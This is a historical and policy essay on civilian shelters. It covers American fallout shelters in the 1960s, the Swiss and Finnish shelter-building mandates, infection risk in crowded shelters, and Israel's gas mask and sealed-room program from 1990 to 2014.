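Family fallout shelters raised the question of whether their owners could use force to keep other people out. In August 1961, a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had equipped his shelter with four rifles to keep his neighbors out and a tear-gas gun in case they got in first. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, advised residents to pack pistols for protection against people fleeing Los Angeles. In September, the Jesuit writer L. C. McHugh argued that the right of self-defense covered a lifesaving shelter, and that it was admirable for a Christian to give up his place but not a duty.

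Other clergy were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it "utterly immoral" to drive neighbors away with a gun, and thought the person most needed after an attack was the least likely to dig a private hole. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder. Billy Graham said he could not stay in a shelter while his neighbor had no protection. Former President Eisenhower said he would walk out of a shelter if his wife and children were not in it with him.

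Karp's American Heritage article treats the clergy's attack as the beginning of the end for the home shelter. The attack may have made owners more secretive. Contractors reported that nearly all customers wanted secrecy, and a Milwaukee firm advertised unmarked trucks. But demand had never been strong. By November 19, 1961, only 19 people had applied for a shelter permit in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and had a population of 3.5 million. The moral argument more likely gave a respectable reason to hesitant people who were already deciding against a shelter.

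The quarrel over admitting neighbors depended on scarcity. A shelter built for six could not hold everyone on the street, and each extra person would use up air, water and food. Contagious disease instead gives families a reason to help protect their neighbors, because a neighbor who avoids infection cannot pass it on. A family short of masks or food would still face some of the same choices.

### The public program

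Kennedy's request to Congress was mostly for public shelters. He asked for $207.6 million for the Defense Department's civil defense work in fiscal year 1962, and Congress approved it. Civil defense had received $620 million in total over the previous eleven years. The largest item in the 1962 request was $93 million to survey the nation's buildings and mark those usable as shelters, followed by $58.8 million for supplies. The House Appropriations Committee recommended refusing a further $47.2 million to move government wheat closer to cities and halving a separate $26 million request for emergency medical supplies.

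Architects and engineers looked for buildings with room for at least 50 people and a protection factor of 100, though officials would consider buildings with less protection if they could be improved. The Defense Department expected to find 50 million spaces, enough for about a quarter of the population. It estimated that finding and marking each space would cost a little under $2, and stocking it about $2 more. A $725 shelter kit shared by a family of four cost about $180 a person, before labor. The House committee wanted the government to build underground group shelters for everyone, which it estimated would cost up to $100 a person, or $20 billion in total.

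Engineers inspected 105,244 large buildings in New York City, and about 19,000 became shelters, according to *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* (Klara, 2017). The government ordered 400,000 outdoor signs with three yellow triangles, printed with reflective paint so people could find them by the flame of a cigarette lighter. The shelters were often only low basements stocked with crackers, medical kits and drums of water. The original plan was for five days of food, stretched if necessary, and a quart of water per person per day for two weeks.

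Location was a worse problem than comfort. About two thirds of the spaces were in areas at risk of direct attack, because large, solid buildings tend to be in city centers. Representative Martha Griffiths complained that the downtown shelters would be nearly empty in a night attack, when office workers were at home in the suburbs. Defense officials answered that nobody could know the Soviet target list, and that an enemy might aim only at military bases or miss. This was a fair argument for using free space where it existed, but that space did not help the suburbs and small towns that had few such buildings.

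Within months, there were reports that water drums were leaking and that some shelters had received no supplies. Planners had specified food that would keep for at least five years, so even a fully stocked shelter might need new rations before the end of the decade, but the 1962 budget included no plan to replace them. In 1971 the government decided to phase out stocking, and it later stopped keeping a list of the shelters. Some owners gave their biscuits to the charity CARE, which shipped them to Africa and Bangladesh, and a farmer in upstate New York fed some to his pigs.

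Money for expansion had run out well before then. In late 1961 Kennedy's advisers, alarmed by the hostility to private shelters, planned about $700 million in additional spending, including grants of up to $25 a space to schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions. President Johnson did not press Congress to pass the grant bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and civil defense received less public attention.

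### What the public wanted in 1963

The 1963 survey is the best evidence that Americans had not rejected shelters altogether, despite the poor sales. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,434 people between late June and early August. The University of Pittsburgh sociologists who ran the study were working for the Office of Civil Defense, which had an interest in favorable answers.

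About nine in ten respondents agreed that fallout shelters gave some chance of living through a nuclear war, and 90 percent thought it desirable for the government to mark and stock shelter spaces. Only 31 respondents owned shelters, so nearly all this support came from people who had not built one. Respondents also greatly overestimated what the country was spending. Their median guess was $4.64 a person per year, or about $869 million in total, when the administration was proposing a $300 million program. They still wanted the country to spend more, with a median of $20.32 a person, or $3.8 billion. Only 5.5 percent wanted to spend less than they believed the country was already spending.

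The spending answers deserve some caution. Ten or twenty dollars per person sounds small, and Nehnevajsa and colleagues acknowledged that few people would have multiplied it by the population to get the total. Nearly a quarter of those who answered said "any amount necessary", which the researchers ranked above every dollar figure when they calculated the median. Respondents were also not about to be billed for the program. The direction of the answers is more believable than the amounts because it was the same in every region and income group.

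Despite public support, 54 percent of respondents knew of nothing that civil defense had done in their community eighteen months after the first shelter signs went up, and only 11 percent said that it had stocked shelters. A quarter of those without a shelter still felt protected in some way, most of them by an improvised space at home, which might be just an ordinary basement.

The survey's findings on trust are fairly encouraging. The swindles of 1961 and 1962 ruined the reputation of shelter sellers, some of whom had posed as civil defense officials, but did not turn the public against the government's program.

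### Would shelters save lives or invite war?

The strategic case for shelters came largely from Herman Kahn, who led a study of civil defense at RAND. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) suggested that protection might give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving a nuclear war as a nation and give the government more freedom of action in foreign policy. Kahn's *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) proposed starting with a program of about $500 million. Kahn told the House committee in 1961 that "it is better to have 20 million dead than 40 million dead", and observed that people who found this revolting still had to agree with it.

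Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that the public program would save at least 10 to 15 million lives in a thermonuclear attack. The House committee supported shelters but called his arithmetic "extremely loose". In the hypothetical attack he cited, 50 million Americans died, three quarters of them from blast, heat and immediate radiation, which left 12 or 13 million deaths from fallout. To save 10 million people, the program would have had to prevent most of these fallout deaths with shelter spaces for a quarter of the population. Deaths avoided by people who would have gone down to a basement without being told could not be counted as lives saved by the program. The Department of Defense (1963) later justified the program with two years of war-gamed attacks, which tested more scenarios but could not show which one an enemy would choose.

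Many scientists thought the official optimism was dangerous. In November 1961 researchers at the Rockefeller Institute pointed out that a bomb exploded high in the air would produce little fallout but an enormous fire. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, called family shelters a hoax and warned that a 50-megaton bomb could create a firestorm a hundred miles across and turn them into firetraps. Kahn's supporters replied that such critics always assumed the worst attack, with every weapon reaching its target. Both sides were right about the attacks they had in mind. Shelters help against fallout but are useless in a firestorm, so their value depends on which kind of attack the enemy chooses.

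Other critics feared that if shelters worked, or leaders believed they did, the government might take more risks in a crisis. RAND had listed a similar freedom of action as a benefit, but Soviet leaders would see it as a threat. They might then build more missiles to offset the shelters, or strike first because they took shelter building as preparation for war. Kahn conceded that such a fear could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The House committee thought weakness more dangerous, and noted that the Soviet Union had an active civil defense program of its own. Kennedy made a more modest claim than either side, telling Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack but was insurance in case of accident, miscalculation or an irrational enemy.

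Shelters can be both useless and provocative, because an adversary reacts to what it thinks a shelter can do. The worst case would be a program that alarmed the enemy and then failed to protect anyone. But the provocation argument works only if the protection is large enough to change someone's plans. Basements for a quarter of the population, many of them next to likely targets, would hardly have persuaded Soviet planners that the United States could fight a nuclear war with limited losses. The argument is stronger against the $20 billion program that the country never built.

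It also requires a rival state that could take advantage of its own safety. A government that secretly planned to release a pathogen would want to vaccinate its population first, so mass protection against disease could in principle arouse the same suspicion. Respirator stocks and better-ventilated hospitals have obvious everyday uses, so they are much harder to mistake for preparation to attack.

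### What can be judged without a war

Kahn was right that shelters would save people who lay under fallout but beyond the blast, and the physics of shielding can be confirmed without a war. The number saved would depend on the targets, the height of the explosions and the wind, and peacetime evidence cannot settle it. The absence of a Soviet attack does not show that shelters deterred or provoked anyone, since no attack came in the years after the program lapsed either.

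The shelters' condition could be inspected, and the record is poor. The public program deserves credit for finding protection at about $4 a space, but it spent its money on the first delivery of supplies and made little provision for upkeep. A marked basement with leaking water drums would still have shielded its occupants from radiation, but they might have had to leave for water within days, when the streets outside were most dangerous.

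Leaving families to buy their own shelters failed, even under conditions that should have favored it. Only about one family in fifty prepared a shelter, although Americans were frightened, the president had personally urged them to act, loans were available and national magazines were providing free publicity. Sales were poor partly because shelters were expensive, hard to assemble and useful in only one kind of disaster. A cheap item that works straight out of the box might sell better. But however well shelters had sold, the families least able to buy or install one would have remained unprotected.

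Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York proposed requiring every homeowner to build a shelter, but he withdrew the proposal in 1960 after heavy criticism. Switzerland and Finland did write shelter requirements into their building laws.

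## Required shelters in Switzerland and Finland

In May 1959, 62.3 percent of Swiss voters, all of them men, approved a civil protection clause in the federal constitution, according to the online magazine Newly Swissed. A 1963 law then required a shelter in every new home. Finland had resumed building shelters in 1954 and soon required them under apartment blocks and offices. Switzerland now has about as many shelter places as residents, and Finland has places for 86 percent of its people.

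### The Swiss duty to build or pay

Anyone who builds housing in a Swiss municipality that is short of shelter places must include a shelter, equip it with bunks and dry toilets, and maintain it. If the municipality already has enough places, or a shelter is technically impossible, the owner instead pays 1,400 Swiss francs for each place not built, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*. These fees pay for public shelters and for renovating old ones. The authorities inspect every shelter at least once every ten years, and owners must be able to clear and prepare theirs within five days.

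The fee is based on a calculation in VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the Swiss defense department's explanation of rules that took effect in January 2026. Engineers compared shelters for 25 to 200 people with ordinary cellars of the same area and found an average extra cost of 1,400 francs a place. The old fee, 400 to 800 francs, had favored owners who were allowed to pay instead of building.

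The Swiss federal government subsidized shelter construction for years, so owners did not always bear the full cost. In 1984 the country was spending half a billion francs a year on shelters, Swissinfo reports. By 2006 it had 8.6 million places, enough for 114 percent of the population. *Suomalaiset väestönsuojat heijastavat aikansa uhka-arvioita* (Kyrenius, 2025) gives 9.3 million places in 370,000 shelters, or 107 percent. That percentage assumes 8.7 million residents, but Switzerland now has about nine million, so the true figure is probably closer to 100. Construction has continued, but the population has grown faster. Coverage also varies by canton, with 107 percent in Bern and 76 percent in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*.

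### Finland's size threshold

Finnish law requires a shelter in any new building, or group of buildings on one site, with at least 1,200 square meters of floor space where people live, work or otherwise stay permanently. The threshold is 1,500 square meters for factories, warehouses and assembly halls. These rules appear in a Finnish government draft bill from June, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi pelastuslain, ajoneuvolain 30 §:n ja autoverolain 14 §:n* (2026). In 2022 Finland had about 50,500 shelters with 4.8 million places.

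Property owners pay for construction and upkeep. Kyrenius, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Finnish system and trains shelter inspectors, regards this as its defining feature. Builders add about 800 shelters with 100,000 places in a typical year, at a cost of €60–80 million. About half of that is the extra cost of building the rooms as shelters rather than ordinary space, or about €300–400 per place. The bill also gives a range of €30–60 per square meter of housing, or €1,800–3,600 for a 60-square-meter apartment with one or two residents. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the true cost per place may be well above €400. Developers can recover some of the extra cost because the shelter does not count toward the floor area they are allowed to build. Where land is expensive, this can offset most of it.

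### How a building rule raises uptake

An American family in 1961 had to decide to buy a shelter, find an honest seller, borrow the money and assemble it. In Switzerland, a developer planning a block of 38 rooms in a town short of shelter places has to provide about 25 of them. At the average cost per place, that comes to 35,000 francs, though a shelter this small costs somewhat more per place. If the building costs five million francs, the shelter adds 0.7 percent. The developer is digging a basement anyway, cannot save much by paying the fee instead, and has competitors who face the same rule.

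Residents then pay for the shelter through the purchase price or rent, as they do for the stairs and plumbing. Most shelter components last about 40 years, so 1,400 francs per person works out to 35 francs a year, before interest and upkeep. Nobody has to decide again whether to have a shelter when a tenant moves out. Residents get the same protection whether they rent or own, and whether they fear war or think it impossible.

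Finns are much less thorough about optional precautions. In a national survey, *Kansalaisten omatoiminen varautuminen ja kriisinkestävyys 2023*, only 35 percent rated their own preparedness as fairly good or very good. Self-ratings and counts of shelter places measure different things, but it is unlikely that 86 percent of Finns would have bought a place voluntarily.

This method is slow. At 100,000 places a year, Finland would need 56 years to cover its present population from nothing. VBS acknowledges that adding a shelter to an existing building is often impossible or disproportionately expensive, so a country has to pass the law decades before it needs the protection.

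### Car parks, sports halls and wine cellars

Finnish shelters nearly always have a peacetime use. Residents of apartment blocks keep their belongings in them, and cities use the large rock shelters as car parks and sports halls. Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) also mentions swimming pools and a theme park. Swiss shelters serve as wine cellars and party rooms, and one owner installed a pottery kiln.

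The Finnish Interior Ministry credits everyday use with keeping the shelters in fairly good condition. People who use a room every week notice leaks, whereas the stocked basements in American cities deteriorated unnoticed. Everyday use also makes the cost easier to accept, since the owner gets a storeroom or parking space even if there is never a war.

In an emergency, Finnish owners have 72 hours to empty and prepare a shelter. The City of Pori (2022) warns residents that an unprepared shelter protects people only by its structure, because its ventilation and seals are not yet working. Three days may be enough if a crisis worsens slowly, but in a surprise attack many shelters would still be full of stored items such as bicycles.

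### Old filters and distant places

A shelter's concrete shell lasts 80 to 100 years, about twice as long as its ventilation and filters. The 2026 Swiss rules therefore require owners to replace the ventilation and filters within five years of an inspection that finds the shelter is at least 40 years old. A shelter that is just under 40 at one inspection may not be inspected again for ten years, so some filters could be 55 years old before owners replace them.

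Critics of the rules objected to replacing parts that still looked sound. VBS answered that inspectors cannot tell by looking whether a sealed gas filter works, and that running a ventilation unit briefly does not prove it would work in an emergency. This supports replacement, but it also means that passing an inspection is weak evidence that a filter works.

Money for renovating the shelters may also fall short. At the end of 2022 the cantons held about 880 million francs in fees, or roughly 95 francs per shelter place. Several respondents doubted that this would be enough, and most cantons refused to cover a shortfall. Many cantons had charged less than the maximum fee, and some of the money had gone to other purposes. The federal office has no reliable figures on the shelters' age and condition, so it cannot know how much the renovations will cost. Separately, the federal government plans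 to renew about 200 civil defense command and staging posts over fifteen years for 220 million francs, and surplus posts may become public shelters.

Finland has slightly better evidence on the condition of its shelters. A ministry study of 245 inspection records found 91 percent of shelters fit for use against conventional weapons and 83 percent against gas and radiation, according to a ministry release carried by IEU Monitoring. The sample covers only inspected shelters. Some owners did not know they had to arrange inspections, and their shelters are probably in worse condition. Certification for inspectors is voluntary, and the public register lists 16 people. If these 16 did all the inspections, each would have to inspect more than 300 shelters a year. An inspection costs €500–800 and the usual small repairs about €150, but a new ventilation unit costs over €10,000, and many shelters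 need two.

If 83 percent of Finland's places would work against gas or radiation, they could protect at most about 71 percent of the population. The real share would be lower because people in one region can't use spare places in another. Helsinki has 34 percent more places than residents, while South Ostrobothnia has places for only 48 percent of its residents. In a March 2024 debate in the Finnish Parliament, *Muntlig fråga om antalet befolkningsskydd och deras skick* (2024), a member pointed out that more than 250 municipalities, with 1.9 million inhabitants, had places for fewer than half their residents. Small houses are below the size threshold for required shelters, so people in the countryside would have to improvise shelters or leave.

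Even people with a shelter place may be far from it. Swiss planning allows a walk of up to 30 minutes, or 60 in the mountains, which is too long if missiles are minutes away. It also assigns places near people's homes, but commuters spend the day elsewhere, and the federal office is working on a separate plan for them.

### Attempts to end the duty

Public support for the Swiss requirement weakened after the Cold War, and in 2010 Switzerland considered abolishing it. Instead, a 2012 reform limited it to larger buildings in areas that lacked shelter places. The new threshold was 38 rooms, though The Local's *‘Strong interest in shelters’* (2023) mistakenly reports it as 38 apartments. In April 2023 a leaked federal report led The Swiss Times to publish *Switzerland to phase out private bomb shelters* (2023), but the plan concerned only shelters with seven places or fewer. The federal office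 now denies that it intends to abolish even those altogether, though it has stopped building new ones.

Swiss shelter rules have been stricter since January 2026. Extensions and conversions that create new living space now count as new buildings, and cantons can require shelters in buildings with fewer than 38 rooms where there are too few shelter places. Municipalities must also put bunks and toilets into public shelters that lack them. The homeowners' association opposed the higher fee and proposed one of 465 to 930 francs, but most of those consulted supported the reform and cited the war in Ukraine.

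Finland also loosened its rules in 2011, when it raised the building size at which a shelter is required and stopped requiring cities to build public shelters. In 2019, member of parliament Jussi Wihonen asked the government how it would phase out the shelter requirement to make construction cheaper (Finnish Parliament, *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om regeringens åtgärder för att avveckla normer*, 2019). The invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case for requiring shelters. In its *Lausunto* (2023), the Helsinki City Rescue Department asked for state help with repairs and a renewed duty to build public shelters.

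Finland's 2026 draft bill would put requirements for shelter inspections and a plan for opening each shelter into the law itself, and let rescue authorities fine owners who have no plan. The government ruled out extending the duty to build shelters because of the cost. Property owners accept the existing duty but don't want stricter standards for old shelters, according to *Lausunto* (2026), a response from their trade association, Rakli.

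### Law or national character?

A culture of preparedness may not fully explain why Switzerland and Finland have so many shelters, though people often credit it. Sweden and Norway are also small countries with long traditions of conscription and trust in government, but Norway stopped building shelters in 1998 and Sweden in 2002. Norway now has shelter places for only 45 percent of its population.

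In 2006 Sweden had 7.2 million shelter places, enough for about 81 percent of its population, while Finland had 3.4 million, enough for about 70 percent, according to Swissinfo. Twenty years later Sweden has room for 7 million people, about two thirds of its larger population, and the Riksdag's *More protective spaces to give stronger protection in the event of heightened alert* describes this as inadequate. Finland added 1.4 million places between 2006 and 2022, close to the 1.6 million expected at a rate of 100,000 a year. The building law explains most of the change in both countries.

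Wartime memory can't be the deciding factor either. Norway gave up building shelters even though Germany occupied it in the Second World War. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars, and an official quoted by Fakti traces its program to fear of nuclear war. Memory and geography probably matter more for whether a country keeps its shelter law once the danger seems to have passed. Finland, for example, fought off a Soviet invasion and still has a long border with Russia.

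Unlike a voluntary program, which has to convince each household, a shelter mandate needs enough public trust and consent to pass and stay in force. Governor Rockefeller could not get that consent in New York. Conscription helps more with running shelters than with building them, since Swiss civil defense relies on conscripts and is short of staff. The upper age limit for service rose to 40 in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to raise maximum civil defence age to 40*.

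Housing type may be a greater obstacle to copying Finland's shelter rules than culture is. Most American suburban houses of the 1960s would have been far too small to need a shelter under them. Since July 2026, Estonia has similarly required public shelters in new buildings of at least 10,000 square meters and private ones in some smaller buildings, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *From the beginning of July, shelters and places of refuge must be built*.

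### Airborne disease in a crowded shelter

Swiss shelters have filters for nuclear, biological and chemical agents, and a valve that keeps the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside. Airborne pathogens travel in small particles, so an intact filter that catches fine dust should remove most of them from the incoming air. This could help during an anthrax release, when occupants would need clean air only until the cloud had passed.

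However, the filter helps only if someone knows there is a cloud. Kyrenius explains that Finnish shelters normally draw in outside air without passing it through the special filter, because the filter has a limited life and reduces the airflow. If a pathogen were released in secret, no one would have a reason to switch the filter on. Occupants can also seal the shelter, but in a typical residential shelter carbon dioxide reaches dangerous levels after an hour or two.

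The filter cleans only incoming air, so it doesn't remove virus that an infected occupant breathes out. In a well-mixed room, the concentration eventually settles at the amount of virus released per hour divided by the volume of clean air supplied per hour. If filtering the incoming air halves the airflow, it doubles the concentration of virus from an infected person inside. In a sealed shelter, the concentration keeps rising. Occupants also sit close together, with 0.75 square meters each in Finland and 1 square meter each in Switzerland. Each person gives off 100–120 watts of heat, so fifty people warm the room as much as a 5 to 6 kilowatt heater, and that heat would make masks hard to tolerate.

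Larger shelters are more likely to contain an infected person. If 1 percent of the population is infectious and cases are distributed randomly, a shelter for seven people has a 7 percent chance of admitting at least one case. The chance is 39 percent for fifty people and 87 percent for two hundred. During an air raid, the bombs would usually be the greater danger. In an epidemic without bombs, people would be safer at home with their own households, especially since Swiss planners expect shelter stays of hours or days and an epidemic can last for months. Shelters built for biological threats would need to keep groups small, but Switzerland favors large shelters because they cost less per place.

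## Gas masks and sealed rooms in Israel, 1990–2014

In the autumn of 1990, Israel began giving its citizens gas masks and antidote injectors in case Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities the following January, and millions of people put on their masks. None of the missiles carried chemicals, so the masks could not save anyone from gas. They could still cause injuries, which Israeli doctors recorded in unusual detail.

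### A kit for every citizen

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and Saddam Hussein threatened Israel with chemical weapons. The Israeli army had masks in storage and planned to start handing them out near the end of the year. Foreign Minister David Levy wanted to issue them at once, but Defense Minister Moshe Arens and army commanders preferred to wait, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israeli Ministers Postpone Decision on Timing of Gas Mask Distribution*. Civilians had damaged or misused masks in an earlier trial. The commanders also worried that handing out masks would cause panic and that Saddam would take it as a sign that Israel was about to strike first.

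The army began distribution on October 7. By mid-January it had almost 4 million kits for a population of 4.7 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Builds Massive Civil Defense System to Weather an Iraqi Attack* (1991) reported that it was nearly impossible to find an Israeli who had not picked one up. Each kit held a mask, an atropine injector to counteract nerve gas, gauze pads and a powder for the skin. Health Minister Ehud Olmert said that preparing for a chemical attack had cost "tens of millions of dollars". A military official said the system was meant to last "for eternity", and that computers would send children a birthday card when they outgrew their masks.

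Officials also told every household to seal a room with tape and plastic sheeting and to stock it with food and water. When the siren sounded, people were to put on their masks, tape up the door, lay towels soaked in bleach along the bottom and listen to the radio. This was difficult for some people living alone. The CIA published an account by someone in Tel Aviv who had dislocated a shoulder and could find nobody to help tape up the windows.

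Many people didn't know how to use the kits. In the last days before the war, radio stations took many calls from anxious people with questions, and some callers had already opened kits they were supposed to keep closed. The government had also bought too few of the masks that fit over beards, so rabbis ruled that religious men could shave in an emergency.

Israel's gas mask distribution largely left out Palestinians in the occupied territories. The government at first offered them kits only for sale, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Sunday, October 7, 1990*, and later began giving kits to Jewish settlers there. A Bethlehem resident sued. Government lawyers argued that rioters would use the masks against tear gas, but Justice Aharon Barak angrily rejected that argument, and on January 14, 1991, the High Court ordered the government to give Palestinians masks too. JTA's *Few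 Palestinians to Get Gas Masks Despite Order from the High Court* (1991) reported that only 170,000 masks remained for the territories' 1.4 million residents. If all of the roughly 100,000 settlers received one, the rest would cover about 5 percent of the Palestinians.

### How a sealed room works

A sealed room slows gas but does not keep it out. Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund (1993), in *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*, show that people who stay inside long enough receive about the same dose as people outdoors, but over a longer time. A little gas leaks in while the cloud passes, and then it leaks out just as slowly.

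Suppose a cloud takes ten minutes to pass a room whose air takes ten hours to replace. The concentration inside reaches only about a sixtieth of the level outside. People who air the room as soon as the cloud has gone breathe in very little. If they wait an hour, they receive about a tenth of the outdoor dose, and if they wait ten hours, almost two thirds. The room therefore protects people well only if someone can quickly tell them when to open the windows.

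### Deaths from the masks

The first missiles landed soon after 2 a.m. on January 18, 1991, and the alert lasted 140 minutes. In that time, about a fifth of the outdoor dose would have entered the room described above, and frightened people had to breathe through tight masks. Barach, Rivkind and colleagues (1998), in *Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War*, found that deaths from suffocation, heart attack, cardiac arrest and stroke rose abruptly on the first day. They thought the length of the alert might explain much of the extra risk.

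Iraq hit Israel with 39 missiles over about the next five weeks. Lewis and colleagues count two people killed directly and about 230 injured, nearly all of them lightly. They also count seven people who suffocated because they used their masks improperly and five who died of heart attacks linked to the missile strikes.

The filter came with a plastic seal to keep out moisture, and anyone who put on the mask with the seal still in place could not breathe. *Untoward effects of gas masks during Persian Gulf war*, a 1991 letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, attributes all seven reported suffocations to this mistake. A week into the war, the Health Ministry's director counted eight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Issues New Warning on Use of Gas Masks*. He explained that people put the seal back after an alert to make the filter last longer, then forgot to remove it at the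 next one. This cannot explain deaths during the first alert, when the victims had presumably never taken the seal off.

Sources also disagree about what caused the earliest deaths. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that three women and a three-year-old child suffocated in their masks on the first night. JTA's *Israelis Enjoy a Day of Calm After 2 Days of Missile Attacks* agrees about the child but reports that the women were believed to have died of heart attacks. The child, a girl, apparently struggled as her parents tried to put the mask on her. If the count of seven includes these women, masks may have killed as few as four people. Official casualty figures changed repeatedly during the war, and Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Casualties and Damage* advises treating them with caution.

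Deaths from a sealed filter can be attributed to the mask with some confidence. By contrast, two women died of heart attacks when a missile hit a Tel Aviv suburb on January 22, and an army radio report attributed their deaths to the impact. It is harder to explain a heart attack in an elderly person who had spent two hours afraid in a sealed room, breathing through a filter. Fear and the effort of breathing could both have contributed, and the published totals do not separate them.

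### Injectors, heaters and false alarms

The atropine injectors caused many more injuries than the masks but apparently no deaths among children. Amitai, Almog and colleagues (1992), in *Atropine Poisoning in Children During the Persian Gulf Crisis*, surveyed emergency departments over four months and found 268 children who had come in after an injector was misused. Three quarters of the injections were in a finger or palm, which suggests that the children had been playing with the device. Some children received 17 times the normal dose for their age. Of the 240 children whom doctors evaluated, 48 percent had effects beyond the site of the injection and 8 percent had severe poisoning, but none had seizures or life-threatening heart rhythms.

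Amitai and colleagues concluded that the risk was low enough to justify giving injectors to children in danger of a nerve gas attack. Their survey is good evidence that an accidental dose is survivable, but whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the chance of an attack, which emergency departments cannot measure.

Heating a sealed room in winter could cause carbon monoxide poisoning. *Hyperbaric oxygen treatment for carbon monoxide intoxication acquired in the sealed room*, a 1991 article in the Israel Journal of Medical Sciences, describes six patients who were poisoned this way and recovered after treatment with pressurized oxygen. JTA reported that a coal heater killed a mother and her two teenage sons while they slept in a room they had sealed against an Iraqi attack. Barach and colleagues also noted hip fractures from falls and irritated airways from the bleach.

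Lewis and colleagues count another 815 people who went to hospital, mostly with acute anxiety or after injecting themselves with atropine. More than half of these casualties came from five false alarms in the first few days. The first day of attacks accounted for 64 percent of the hospital cases of anxiety and atropine injection, and the second attack for another 15 percent. People evidently adapted quickly, so more practice beforehand might have prevented many of the injuries. Barach and colleagues fault the planners for not foreseeing the need for better-fitting masks, hands-on training and special guidance for older people.

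Practice would not have removed every risk. *Complications from supervised mask use in post-operative surgical patients* (1999) describes three severely ill patients who developed complications during the first attack, although hospital staff were supervising their mask use. One had a dangerously fast and irregular heartbeat, another began bleeding again, and the third had a severe anxiety attack.

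### How the instructions changed

On January 25, a week after the first missiles, the government told people to throw the filter seals away. The Health Ministry's director said a filter would last several months as long as no moisture or gas got into it, so there was no need to reseal it. Officials could easily have made this correction in October.

Officials also learned to end alerts in stages. Once experts had confirmed that a warhead was conventional, officials let people leave their sealed rooms region by region, according to JTA's *Israelis Becoming Sound Experts Identifying Scuds by Their Whoosh*. But they never stopped telling people to treat each new missile as chemical.

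After the war, the army stopped requiring everyone to put on a mask at the first siren. Instead, people would go into the sealed room and wait for a second siren. JTA's *IDF Issues New Civil Defense Rules as False Alarms Sound* adds that the army increased the number of warning zones from six to ten, so that fewer people would put on masks at each alarm. In a real chemical attack, people would put on their masks somewhat later, but they would avoid many hours of unnecessary mask wearing.

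### Would the masks have worked?

During the war, State Comptroller Miriam Ben-Porat, the government's chief auditor, sent Arens a secret warning about the masks. The newspaper Ha'aretz later published her charge that about 1.4 million masks, roughly a third of the kits, were unfit for use. Arens and the army's chief of staff flatly denied it. According to JTA, the Defense Ministry also called the figure wrong but conceded that as many as 860,000 masks could have been ineffective. Because the ministry had a strong incentive to keep the number low, its concession is more informative than the denial.

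Part of the dispute was about how much protection a mask had to give. Ha'aretz reported that the civilian masks had a protection factor of 100, against 1,000 for the army's. A factor of 100 may be enough for someone who is also in a sealed room, and the ministry defended its older masks as giving "reasonable" protection to people who stayed in a gas-proof room and had atropine. Experts told Ha'aretz that this ignored people caught outdoors or in rooms that a direct hit had broken open. The missiles damaged about 4,100 buildings, so broken rooms were a realistic concern.

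After the war, UN inspectors found chemical warheads for Iraq's missiles, confirming that the danger had been real. Under Lewis and colleagues' assumptions, one such warhead would have killed about 60 to 180 unprotected people in Tel Aviv in average weather, and many more in unfavorable weather. They doubted that even the best civil defense program could cut deaths by much more than 90 percent.

If Israel's masks and sealed rooms had done that well, they would have saved about 54 to 162 people from a single warhead. Ignoring money and other injuries, the expected number of lives saved would then exceed the seven lost to suffocation if the chance of one such strike was above roughly 4 to 13 percent. Hundreds of thousands of masks were faulty, so the chance would have to be higher. But most of the seven deaths were avoidable, and a mask that could not be worn with the seal on would have made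 the decision much easier.

### Recall, reissue and the queues of 2013

The army spent the following years asking people to exchange their kits for newer ones. J. Weekly reported that millions still had not done so seven years after the war, and blamed a national habit of denial. People may also have concluded that the danger was over, since weeks of sheltering in sealed rooms had passed without a gas attack.

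In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the government again told Israelis to seal a room. Razia Izraely was converting her daughter's bedroom but did not know whether the room would protect them. "But I have to do something," she said in *Israel Tells Its Citizens to Ready Their 'Sealed Rooms'*, a Los Angeles Times article. Iraq did not attack Israel. The government decided that year to take the masks back, and the army collected them in 2007 and 2008.

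Olmert, by then prime minister, won his security cabinet's approval for a plan to issue upgraded masks. JTA reported that officials cautioned the public not to link the plan to any expected conflict with Iran or Syria. Distribution resumed in 2010, but funding never covered the whole population. *Gas Masks*, a November 2013 analysis by Meir Elran and David Friedman of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, says more than a third of the public could not get a mask even if they asked for one. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2010), a weaker source, reports that a new mask design had proved defective and that Israel had struggled to find foreign suppliers, especially of masks for infants.

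On August 21, 2013, the Syrian government attacked rebels with chemical weapons, and the United States threatened to respond with force. Anxious Israelis crowded the distribution centers (Al-Monitor, 2013). Demand for masks returned within days, but a factory cannot make up a shortage of several million that quickly. Israel's National Security Council suggested charging people for the missing masks, which would have left the poorest unprotected.

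Five months later, the government decided to stop supplying masks to the public. When the distribution centers closed in early 2014, about 63 percent of civilians had received one, according to The Times of Israel. Limited production continued for search-and-rescue teams.

### The argument over ending the program

Elran and Friedman cite estimates that it would have cost 1.4 billion shekels to give masks to everyone who lacked one, and 300 million shekels a year for 25 years to maintain and replace the masks. About 40 percent of some 8 million people had no mask, so each missing mask would have cost roughly 440 shekels, or about $125. Upkeep over the 25 years would have totaled 7.5 billion shekels, more than five times the cost of completing the distribution, but only about 37 shekels per person a year.

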